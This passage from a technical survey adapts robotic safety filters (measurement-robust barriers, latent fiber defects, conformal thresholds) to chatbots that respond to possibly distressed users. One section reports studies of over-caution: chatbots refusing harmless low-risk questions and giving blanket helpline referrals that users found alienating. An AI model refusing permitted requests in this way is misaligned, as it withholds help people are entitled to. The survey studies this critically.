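In the running example, the designer knows the detector's error rates, so Bayes' rule gives an exact belief. A real estimator is usually a neural network, and nobody knows exactly how its errors vary with the user, the topic or the wording. A guarantee about the belief protects the user only if some assumption about the network's errors holds. Roboticists have studied several such assumptions, mostly for robots that rely on cameras.

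### Adding a margin for bounded error

The simplest assumption is that the estimate is never wrong by more than a known amount, ε. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use it to make the barrier condition stricter. If the true state is x and the controller has only an estimate x̂ within ε of it, an action u must satisfy

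A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

h is the barrier function, A is the rate at which h changes if the controller does nothing, and B(x̂)u is the change that the action adds. As before, α limits how fast h may fall. K₁, K₂ and K₃ measure how sharply A, α(h) and B can differ between neighbouring states. The margin grows in proportion to ε, so when ε is zero, this is the ordinary barrier condition. Stronger actions need a larger margin because their effects are also less certain.

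Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the idea on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, which had to stay behind a line. A camera estimated its position. With an ordinary barrier, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With a margin for errors of up to 0.4 metres, both stayed behind the line.

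The researchers obtained the 0.4 metres by comparing the camera's estimates with those of a motion-capture system, which they treated as the truth. For distress, the closest substitutes for motion capture are a clinical interview, a validated questionnaire or the judgement of several experts. All are less exact. For example, the psychologists in the study by Areias and colleagues often disagreed about when risk began.

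The bound must also hold for every user. Dean and colleagues note that machine learning research usually studies average error, and a small average can hide a few very large errors. For a yes-or-no state such as distress, individual errors will often be large. If an estimator assigns a 5% probability of distress to a distressed user, its error is 0.95, even if 5% was a reasonable estimate given the messages.

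A designer could instead bound the error in the probability. The running example's filter allows an ordinary reply followed by a supportive one only if p is at most 0.088. If the estimated probability might be off by 0.05, the filter can allow this plan only when the estimate is at most 0.038. If the estimate might be off by 0.09, the filter can never allow the plan. This bound would be a statistical estimate, because nobody can check the probability for a single user. They can only check the share of distressed users in a group with similar estimates.

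Two other parts of the theory fit cameras better than conversations. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, but users in different states can send the same message. They also model an estimator whose error at a given state is at most

K₄r + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within distance r of that state, and K₄ and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples would halve the second term. Dangerous states tend to have the fewest examples. If 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 50 of them.

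The error bound can be slightly wrong even in a simulation. Dean and colleagues trained an estimator on 800 camera images and allowed for errors of up to 0.2. In the test run with the margin, the largest error was 0.201, although the simulated Segway stayed safe. In conversation, errors could exceed the bound by much more when a user writes in a way absent from the training data. Measurement-robust barriers are vulnerable to this type of problem because they assume a fixed error bound, and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses it for robots.

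*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a barrier that designers can construct without knowing how large the estimation error is. No barrier can make up for messages that reveal nothing about the user, so the protection this one gives must still depend on how good the estimate is.

### Errors inside the latent

A neural network compresses its observations into an internal vector called a *latent*. A latent has fewer dimensions than the full state, so defining a safe set over latents can make the computation much easier. But keeping the latent in a safe set doesn't necessarily keep the real system safe.

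*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the margin needed when the network predicts its own latents imperfectly. An *encoder* turns each true state into a latent, and a model predicts the next latent from the current one. Let γ be the largest possible gap between the predicted latent and the encoding of the true next state. Let h be a barrier function on latents, and let K be the most h can change per unit of distance between latents.

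If the predictions were perfect, the barrier condition would guarantee that h(next) ≥ (1 − α)h(now), where α is now a number between 0 and 1. An error of γ can lower h by at most a further Kγ, so

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)h(now) − Kγ.

Suppose h(now) is at least −Kγ/α. Then h(next) is at least

(1 − α)(−Kγ/α) − Kγ = −Kγ/α,

so h never falls below this level. If K = 1, γ = 0.02 and α = 0.2, it can fall as low as −0.1. The designer must therefore place the barrier so that every state with a latent down to −0.1 is still safe.

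The margin can be larger than necessary. Lutkus and colleagues tested a related stability guarantee on a simulated cart balancing a pole. Their formula gave a margin of 3.13, while a direct calculation along simulated runs gave 1.93. The theory also assumes that the present state and the action fully determine the next state. A user's next message is partly random, so a version for dialogue would need either a large γ or a probabilistic guarantee.

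Even if the network's predictions were perfect, a safe state and an unsafe one could map to the same latent. Lutkus and colleagues count a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. In dialogue, this rule is almost as strict as allowing no chance of failure.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, add a second margin for this problem. They call the set of true states that share a latent z its *fiber*. Let H(x) be the true safety of state x, which is negative if the state is unsafe, and choose one reference state x_z in each fiber. The *fiber defect* is

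D(z) = the largest value of H(x_z) − H(x) over all reachable states x in the fiber.

It measures how much less safe the true state could be than the reference state. If h(z) never exceeds the safety of the reference state, and the conditions for the first margin hold, then at every moment

H(x) ≥ h(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Kγ/α + D_max),

where D_max is the largest defect of any latent that can occur. This formula alone still allows H to be negative. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the controller can still satisfy the barrier condition.

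The meal plan of 1,200 calories a day might have a true safety of 0.8 for most readers but −0.6 for a reader recovering from anorexia. If their messages are identical, they share a latent. With a typical reader as the reference, the fiber defect is 1.4. The latent barrier is at most 0.8, so subtracting the defect gives a guaranteed safety of at most −0.6. This bound is the same whether one reader in ten is recovering from anorexia or one in a million, because the defect is a worst case. A belief would differ between these two cases.

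Mootz and colleagues also construct a system for which no latent barrier can guarantee safety. A hidden quantity grows without affecting the latent, and safety falls without limit as that quantity grows. The latent model makes no prediction errors, and the latent looks safe throughout. Monitoring the latents and actions can't reveal the failure, because a safe run produces exactly the same record. If differences in the hidden quantity shrink over time, the defect can stay finite. A bad mood that passes whatever the chatbot says would fit this milder case, while an eating disorder that worsens without affecting the user's messages is closer to the system they construct.

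They then trained 60 encoders for a cart balancing a pole, where safety depended on the cart's position. For half of them, the training also required that a simple formula could recover the position from the latent. These encoders had a slightly larger average measured error in the latent model (1.29, compared with 0.96 for the others), but their median estimated fiber defect was only 0.03, compared with 0.80. The margins left a usable safe region for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on its track. All these figures come from sampled runs, so they help to compare encoders but don't prove any of them safe.

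A language model could have the same weakness. Its latents might predict the next words well but contain little information about whether the user is in distress, and measuring its prediction error wouldn't reveal this.

Whether better training can help depends on where the information was lost. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the observations never contained. For example, a separate safety encoder could help if a user mentioned an eating disorder fifty messages ago and the chatbot's latent no longer reflects it, but if the user never mentioned it, the chatbot would have to ask to find out.

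### When the observations omit the danger

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested robots whose cameras could not see the fact that safety depended on. In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A colour camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature, which an infrared camera shows directly. Each robot used a *world model*, a network that encodes observations into latents and predicts how actions will change them. A safety filter used the world model's predictions to learn when and how to intervene.

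Kim and colleagues measured how much the encoded images reduced uncertainty about overheating, from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (no uncertainty left). They also tried a third version, which took only colour images as input but was trained to predict infrared images as well.

| Images the robot saw | Images it learned to predict | Uncertainty removed | Lifted the pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 0.22 | 3 of 20 trials |
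| Colour | Colour and infrared | 0.15 | 20 of 20 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 0.85 | 20 of 20 |

Ordinary accuracy would have made the colour camera look much better. A simple classifier using its images labelled 87% of cases correctly, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe cases were given equal weight.

The infrared training seems to have helped the robot learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it did not make colour images more informative. The robot still could not tell when to lift the pan, so it lifted the pan earlier than the robot with both cameras did, and at less consistent temperatures.

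Chatbot developers could use clinical interviews or questionnaires in the same way, training the model to predict the results even though it would see only messages when deployed. The model might learn which replies help distressed users without getting much better at recognising who is distressed. It would then have to give supportive replies to many users who were not distressed.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a vehicle could overheat inside a hot region but looked burnt to the colour camera only after leaving it. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle inside, where it overheated without the camera ever showing it. This resembles the ignorance problem, though here nobody wrote a rule that rewarded ignorance. If a chatbot's training counts only the harm that users report, the chatbot could similarly learn replies that discourage people from reporting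 harm.

In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice and had to avoid spilling any. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once. The colour-only model already recognised spills almost perfectly once they had happened, so better recognition would not have helped it. A chatbot might likewise recognise a crisis reliably but fail to predict which reply will lead to one.

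### Setting a threshold from past failures

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the model unchanged and made the filter more cautious through *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold. They recorded the spill probability the model had predicted for each of the 50 movements that caused a spill, then chose a threshold low enough to catch most of those movements.

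Mootz, Amani and Akhavian state the general rule. Suppose an estimator gives every proposed action a danger score, and the designer has the scores of n past actions that led to failure. Let δ be the acceptable chance of missing such an action. Calculate

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down,

and set the threshold τ at the kth lowest of the n scores. The filter refuses any action that scores τ or more. If the old scores and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, then

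Pr(a new failure-causing action scores below τ) ≤ δ.

The proof is short. With n + 1 exchangeable scores, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. To fall below τ, it must be among the k lowest, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1). That is no more than δ. (Ties can only make a miss less likely.)

The rule works for any estimator, even a poor one, but k must be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 past failures, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. Researchers can spill rice 50 times on purpose to collect failures, but they should not deliberately harm users to calibrate a chatbot, so the cases would have to come from old conversations in which someone had established that a reply led to harm.

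In this rule, δ is the chance that the filter misses a harmful reply, given that the chatbot has proposed one. If 1% of proposed replies are harmful and the filter misses 5% of those, it lets through a harmful reply in about 0.05% of cases. Blocking the harmful replies it catches protects users only if the fallback is safe.

Kim and colleagues aimed to miss at most 12% of spills. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the colour-only filter and the filter with a touch sensor each missed 14%, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the colour-only filter allowed the harmless pouring movement in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with the touch sensor. Calibration had made up for the missing touch information by making the colour-only filter much more cautious.

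The limit is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. With 19 past failures and δ = 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. If the cases are independent, the resulting filter has a 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 14% chance of a true miss rate above 10%. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, the designer would need 59 failures, still with the lowest score as the threshold.

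The guarantee is also an average over users. A filter could meet a 5% limit by catching every harmful reply for 90% of the affected users but missing half of the harmful replies for the other 10%, who might mostly be teenagers.

### When replies change what users write

Exchangeability holds if the old and new cases come independently from the same population and the designer fixed the encoder and scoring method before seeing the calibration cases. A chatbot can violate the first condition by changing its replies.

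Suppose the running example's designer measures the detector's error rates while the chatbot gives only ordinary replies. The chatbot then starts answering every flagged message with a hotline number. Half of the distressed users dislike this and avoid the words that trigger it, so the detector never flags them. Its sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, even though the detector itself has not changed. Starting from p = 0.05, an unflagged message now lowers the true probability of distress only to 0.034, but the system still calculates 0.012.

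*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes the same circular problem for a self-driving car. The car's designers measure how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and use those measurements to set a safety distance. But the new distance changes how the car drives, which changes how pedestrians walk, so the measurements no longer apply.

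Their solution starts with a policy already known to be safe and changes it in rounds. In each round, they collect new data, recalibrate, and enlarge the safety distance to allow for the effect of the next change. This requires a limit on people's reactions, of the form

change in people's behaviour ≤ β × change in the policy.

For a car and a pedestrian, β can come from limits on how strongly their movements affect each other. No comparable limit is known for conversation, where a small change of wording may have no effect or may make the user unwilling to talk.

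The method also needs a lot of data. For an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 600 new runs each time the policy changes. The resulting guarantee is stronger than the average guarantee above because it bounds the error rate for each calibration with a stated level of confidence.

Another approach recalibrates after every change until the policy and people's behaviour both stop changing. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies when this process converges. But *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence doesn't guarantee the error rate after each update. People who use a chatbot before the process converges would have no guarantee.

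*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from an old, safe one. A system can compute exactly how likely each policy is to give a particular reply, so it can estimate the new policy's risk from the old policy's data by giving more weight to replies that the new policy would give more often. Calibration then sets a cap on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of giving a reply. The method assumes that the environment stays the same.

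In principle, this weighting could cover whole conversations, even when replies affect later messages, as long as users would react the same way to the same conversation. But the ratios for each reply multiply, so if the new policy is allowed to make each reply up to 1.2 times as likely, a 30-reply conversation could become up to 1.2³⁰ ≈ 240 times as likely. The estimate could then depend almost entirely on a few old conversations.

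*Adaptive* conformal methods do not need exchangeability. They typically adjust the threshold as errors are discovered, making it stricter after a miss. They guarantee only the average miss rate over a long period, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian note. With a 1% limit and 10,000 harmful proposals, about 100 could get through, and they could all occur in the same week or affect the same group of users.

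Adaptive methods also need feedback on their errors. A car's sensors soon show where a pedestrian went, but a chatbot may never get any sign that a user came to harm. If it treats the absence of reported harm as success, it will relax its threshold when it should tighten it.

### When the same mistake repeats

The running example shows how far related mistakes can distort a belief. Suppose two messages arrive while the user's state stays the same, and the detector flags both. The first flag raises p from 0.05 to 0.30. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the second flag multiplies the odds of distress by 8 again and raises p to 0.77. If the second result only repeats the first, perhaps because the user habitually exaggerates, it adds no evidence and p should stay at 0.30.

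Real detectors will usually fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that the second result copies the first, and suppose that otherwise the two are independent. The second flag then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c)).

| Chance of copying, c | The second flag multiplies the odds by | p after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.41 |
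| 100% | 1 | 0.30 |

A small amount of copying has a large effect because two independent false alarms are rare. A steady user has a 1% chance of receiving both without copying, and a 1.9% chance when c is 10%.

Ignoring the copying makes the chatbot too cautious in this case, but it makes the chatbot too confident when messages are not flagged. Suppose p is 0.30 and the detector does not flag the next two messages, again with no change in the user's state. If the detector's mistakes are independent, p falls to 0.020. The chatbot could then give two ordinary replies in a row with a 0.9% risk of harm, within the 1% limit. If the second result only repeats the first, p is 0.086 and the risk from those two replies is 2.0%.

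A designer can reduce this problem by including the user's way of writing in the hidden state. A user who often exaggerates would then have a higher false-alarm rate, so repeated flags would partly count as evidence of exaggeration. The designer could also apply the worst-case definition of safety to several values of c. Adding another detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. The same limitation applies to the three language models behind Picano and Niyato's candidate models.

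Researchers need several labelled messages from each user to estimate c. A test set with one message per person can be used to measure sensitivity and false alarms accurately, but not whether the network repeats its mistakes on the same person.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share m of distressed users. The chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

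m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n independent cases produces no misses, the designer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. The limit is about 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a miss rate below 1% would then take about 470 cases. These approximations are rough for very small samples, such as the Ash reviewer's six cases.

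Finding 300 true cases takes a lot of reading. A random sample would need about 30,000 conversations if 1% of conversations involve real risk, or about 600,000 messages if only 0.05% of messages do. Reviewers would also have to read the unflagged ones, because they include any cases the detector missed. Using another detector to select likely cases would save work, but might leave out the cases that both detectors miss.

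The cases must also be independent. Three hundred messages from 30 users might count as only 30 cases if the detector tends to make the same mistake throughout a user's messages. The limit on the miss rate would then be about 10% instead of 1%. A designer who wants a separate guarantee for teenagers needs 300 cases from teenagers. A major change in the chatbot's replies may also require a new test.

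These limits affect how quickly a belief should change. Suppose a new detector catches all 300 independent cases and still flags 10% of steady users' messages. To allow for a 1% miss rate, a designer should let an unflagged message divide the odds of distress by at most 0.9/0.01 = 90.

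## Measuring and reducing excess caution

A low miss rate is not enough to judge a filter by, because a filter that replaced every reply with the fallback would never let a harmful reply through, however poor its estimator was. The designer also needs to know how many harmless replies the filter blocks, and why.

### Where the caution comes from

Some excess caution comes from assumptions about the user. Bajcsy and Fisac note that engineers without a good model of human behaviour have usually assumed the worst, which makes machines too cautious even when people behave normally. In the running example, no beliefs were safe when the chatbot had to withstand every possible sequence of messages, because one possibility was a run of three flags, which had only a 0.7% chance.

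The definition of a safe belief also matters. For a user in the same danger, the chatbot could give an ordinary reply at any p up to 0.10 when the 1% limit covered only the next turn, but no belief qualified as safe when the limit covered 20 turns.

Margins for estimation error lower the cut-off further. With the two-turn limit, a margin of 0.05 reduced it from 0.088 to 0.038. This is below the chatbot's starting estimate of 0.05 for distress, so every new user gets the supportive reply until a message gives evidence against distress.

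The margin also makes false alarms last longer. After one flagged message and a supportive reply, an unflagged message brings p down to about 0.07. The chatbot could then return to ordinary replies if there were no margin, but the margin makes it wait for another unflagged message. Over a long conversation, a user who stays steady gets supportive replies on about 12% of turns without the margin and 19% with it.

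Combining two mild precautions can make a chatbot far too cautious. Suppose the designer keeps the 0.05 margin and also allows for a detector that flags only 50% of distressed users' messages, instead of 80%. Under either precaution alone, a user whose messages are never flagged gets an ordinary reply every time. Under both, this user gets a supportive reply on every second turn. An ordinary reply raises p to about 0.07, and with the weaker detector, an unflagged message lowers it only to 0.041, just above the limit. The chatbot has to give a supportive reply before p can fall far enough to allow another ordinary one.

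### The refusals that a representation forces

A latent that merges safe and unsafe cases also makes a filter more cautious. In a November 2026 paper, Mootz and colleagues measure how much caution a latent forces on a filter.

They start with recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous according to what happened next. They group similar latents and actions into *cells*, then calculate the *overlap*, which is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, the overlap is

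D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions there. Those actions make up a share D₀ of all safe actions, so the overlap D₀ is the lowest refusal rate for safe actions that any such filter can achieve on the recorded data. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this rate.

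The running example gives a sense of the measure. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 5% chance of distress, and the chatbot answers each one's next message with an ordinary reply. On average, 50 are distressed and 5 of them come to harm. If the filter knows only whether the detector flagged the message, there are two cells:

| Cell | Harmful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 131 |
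| Not flagged | 1 | 864 |

Both cells contain a harmful reply, so the overlap is 100%. If the filter could detect distress directly, all five harmful replies would be in the cell for distressed users, along with only 45 harmless ones. The overlap would then be 4.5%, so the other 95.5 percentage points come from not knowing who is distressed.

The example also shows how strict the measure is, because one harmful reply is enough to rule out 864 harmless ones. A filter that blocked only the flagged cell would miss one in five harmful replies but refuse just 13% of the harmless ones.

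### An experiment in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal. They placed a block in a different part of the maze for each run. The ball's sensors gave its position and speed, but only the camera images showed the block. A filter checked each action and made the ball brake if the action looked dangerous. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

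They compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first design trained a classifier on the latent of an ordinary world model, which had learned to predict its own next latent without safety labels. The second added the labels to the world model's training. The third trained a separate safety encoder on the labels alone and left planning to the unchanged world model. Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold so that it would miss at most 2% of hazards on average, and all three came within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure.

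| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Classifier given the full state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

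With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. The other two filters stopped the ball short of the goal in more than 60% of the runs where it could have reached it.

The excess caution came from lost information about the block's position. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent distinguished none of the pairs, although its encoder had received images of the block. The filter on the latent trained with labels distinguished 10%, and the filter on the separate encoder's latent distinguished 86%. The separate encoder's latent had only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the others, so its better result came from which information the encoder had learned to keep.

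The pairs also explain why the filter on the ordinary latent missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those that the block caused. Although the filter was too cautious in general, it was not cautious enough about the block, which it couldn't detect. A distress filter could fail in the same way with users whose only sign of distress is something they wrote much earlier.

Better information mattered most when the limit on missed hazards was strict. All three filters refused about 4% of safe actions when they were allowed to miss 20% of hazards. When they were allowed to miss only 0.2%, the separate encoder's filter refused 28% of safe actions and the other two refused about two thirds.

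The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier used its latent. The classifier given the full state refused more safe actions than the one with the separate encoder, even though the full state contains all the relevant facts. When the planner controlled the ball, the separate encoder had a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the recorded data instead of 16%. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latents, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%, and with cells small enough to hold one action each, it would be zero. Overlap can therefore be used to rank latents only when their cells are equally fine.

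### What would have to hold in a conversation

The most basic requirement, as for conformal calibration, is a record of which replies led to harm. Conversations don't come with these labels, unlike the maze, where the simulator registers every contact and about 17% of the recorded actions were hazards.

The situation and the action must also determine the outcome. Mootz and colleagues assume that they do, so a safe label in the maze means that the action really was safe. In the running example, 90% of distressed users who get an ordinary reply come to no harm on that turn. Those replies would be labelled safe, even though they carried a 10% risk of harm. With enough conversations, almost every cell would also contain some harmful reply, and the overlap would be close to 100% for any latent. Labels based on expert judgement of the risk would work better than labels based on outcomes.

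The conversation must also contain the relevant clue, as the maze images did, and the filter needs a harmless fallback. In the maze, the fallback was braking, and in all 2,500 checks the ball stopped without a later collision.

Even in the maze, the calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner chooses. A chatbot's replies are also far from random. The experiment involved only one maze and one world model.

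The paired-scene test would be easier to carry over to dialogue. Clinicians could write pairs of conversations that end with the same request but differ in one earlier disclosure, so that the same reply would suit one user and endanger the other. The share of pairs that a filter separates would show whether its estimator retains such disclosures, and no one would have to be harmed to produce the data.

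### What over-caution costs people who ask for help

Researchers can already roughly measure a chatbot's excess caution by comparing its responses with clinicians' risk ratings. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a test of older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the three directly answered any question that clinicians rated as very high risk. For very low-risk questions, such as those about suicide statistics, ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers every time, while Gemini did so 25% of the time. Gemini's extra caution on these questions withheld harmless information without preventing any dangerous answers.

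*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) examined how such refusals affect people by surveying 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewing 16 of them. One man had told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than two had when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user said she felt ashamed when a refusal implied that she had said something inappropriate. One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

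The survey results are more mixed than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated example refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, with wide disagreement in both groups. Both averages are close to the midpoint, even though the examples came from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented. Participants also rated the long-term effects more favourably than the immediate ones. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided the advice was right. He lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, but others had no such option.

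Referring someone to a helpline achieves little if they don't call. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), there is little evidence that displaying a crisis line works, and in the only study of uptake, about a third of users said they would follow through. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes a person in crisis who grew frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline. The person went to sleep without calling. Sixteen per cent of respondents said they simply went to sleep after talking to an AI. The paper treats this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, but considers it a less desirable outcome than getting help.

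Young people report similar frustrations. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an adolescent describes AI therapy tools that wouldn't continue a conversation about self-injury, and adds that "sometimes I need to talk about it". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the harm from such refusals "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that it could also raise the risk of physical harm. That argument is plausible but conceptual. The interviews and first-hand accounts show that some people find refusals painful, but not how often a refusal makes someone less safe, so they can't replace the invented 5% harm rate for the hotline message in the running example.

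Reducing caution also has risks. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 current chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

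The chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage the dependence discussed earlier. But a chatbot can also repeat a referral without checking on the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and because their users were scripted, the study can't show which approach would keep a real person safer.

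### Predicting people less pessimistically

One way to reduce caution is to narrow the range of behaviour that the system must withstand, but deciding what to leave out is difficult. Bajcsy and Fisac describe finding "appropriate pessimism" as an open challenge.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the system's own belief to set the range of possibilities it guards against. In the main example, a self-driving car doesn't know whether the person crossing the road is on foot or on a faster Segway. A fully cautious car would prepare for both throughout. The paper's car ignores a type of person while it assigns that type a probability below a threshold ε, and prepares for it again if the probability rises. Its plan also accounts for what it will learn as the person moves, so it need not guard now against something it would notice in time.

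The resulting guarantee rests on an assumption that the paper calls the *inference hypothesis*: people never act in a way that fits only types the car currently considers unlikely. In a small version of the problem, which the researchers could solve almost exactly, the new policy and the fully cautious one both avoided every failure in 1,000 trials. The new policy took 4.7 seconds on average and the cautious one 6.3. In a larger version, both policies came from reinforcement learning and had no guarantee:

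| Simulated person | Fully cautious: failed | Fully cautious: did not finish | Learning-aware: failed | Learning-aware: did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for a goal, somewhat erratically | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Hostile, but within the assumption | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Hostile, and breaking the assumption | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

Failed trials also count as unfinished. The learning-aware policy did much better with people who behaved as assumed and much worse with those who did not.

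The assumption would often fail in conversation. The car can brake when it sees a pedestrian change direction, but a distressed user may come to harm without sending another message. At the small version's threshold of 0.2, the running example's chatbot would disregard distress in every user whose first message was unflagged. Of 865 such users, ten are distressed, and an ordinary reply would harm one of them. A threshold of 0.01 would make the chatbot prepare for distress in all 865, including the 855 who are not distressed.

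### Asking before restricting

A system can also reduce its caution by learning more. *Dual control* is the study of actions that both steer a system and reveal something about it. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, apply it to a car that doesn't know whether another driver is paying attention or which lane they prefer. In principle, the car chooses its action u by solving

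V(x, b) = min over u of { cost(x, u) + E[V(x′, b′)] },

where x is the visible state, b is the belief, and x′ and b′ are their next values. The action affects b′, so an informative action earns credit for the better decisions it makes possible later. Aura's rule for choosing replies lacked this feature. The car needs no separate reward for curiosity and investigates the other driver only as far as doing so is likely to improve its own performance.

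Solving the equation exactly is infeasible, so Hu and Fisac approximate it with a small tree of possible futures. In one simulated run, their car approached along the centre of the road, which revealed more about the other driver and left it room to avoid a collision. In another, a planner that didn't seek information stayed stuck behind a driver who would have let it pass. A planner with a bonus for gathering information also had few collisions, but its overall performance was consistently worse.

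The approach has limits as a safety method. The simulations penalised collisions but did not rule them out, and up to 15% of trials ended in one. Each decision took about half a second with one other person and four seconds with three. Robotics researchers are still working on how to explore safely, for example in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026). Hu and Fisac also leave to future work cases where the robot's actions change a person's hidden state, which is the normal case for distress and dependence.

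The obvious way to investigate in a conversation is to ask the user. In the running example, 135 of every 1,000 users are flagged, 40 of them distressed and 95 steady. Suppose the chatbot asks each flagged user a question that is as accurate as the detector, and nobody's state changes while they answer. Based on the answers, the chatbot clears about 86 of the steady users and can return to giving them ordinary replies. It also wrongly clears 8 of the distressed users. The probability of distress among those cleared is 0.086, just under the limit of 0.088.

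This calculation assumes that the question and the detector make different mistakes. If some people hide their distress both in their messages and when asked, the question would clear more than 8 of the 40. An identity check gives much stronger evidence of age, but there is no equivalent for distress.

The people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask more questions. Users said that being asked what they meant would feel less distancing than a refusal. One professional described how clinicians raise their level of concern step by step, asking whether a person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts. Each answer helps determine how much intervention is appropriate, so a clinician doesn't have to treat every mention of suicide as an emergency.

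In the scripted conversations, current chatbots asked about the user's safety in 73% of their first replies. They urged the user to seek help in 8,818 later replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those. A user who fears that a crisis line will send the police needs a different suggestion from one who can't afford a therapist, and the chatbot can't tell them apart without asking.

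### Smaller interventions

A filter may also do less each time it steps in. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested this with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. A conventional filter left the driver alone until the last possible moment, then took over completely. Their gentler filter acted earlier and made the smallest correction that satisfied

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

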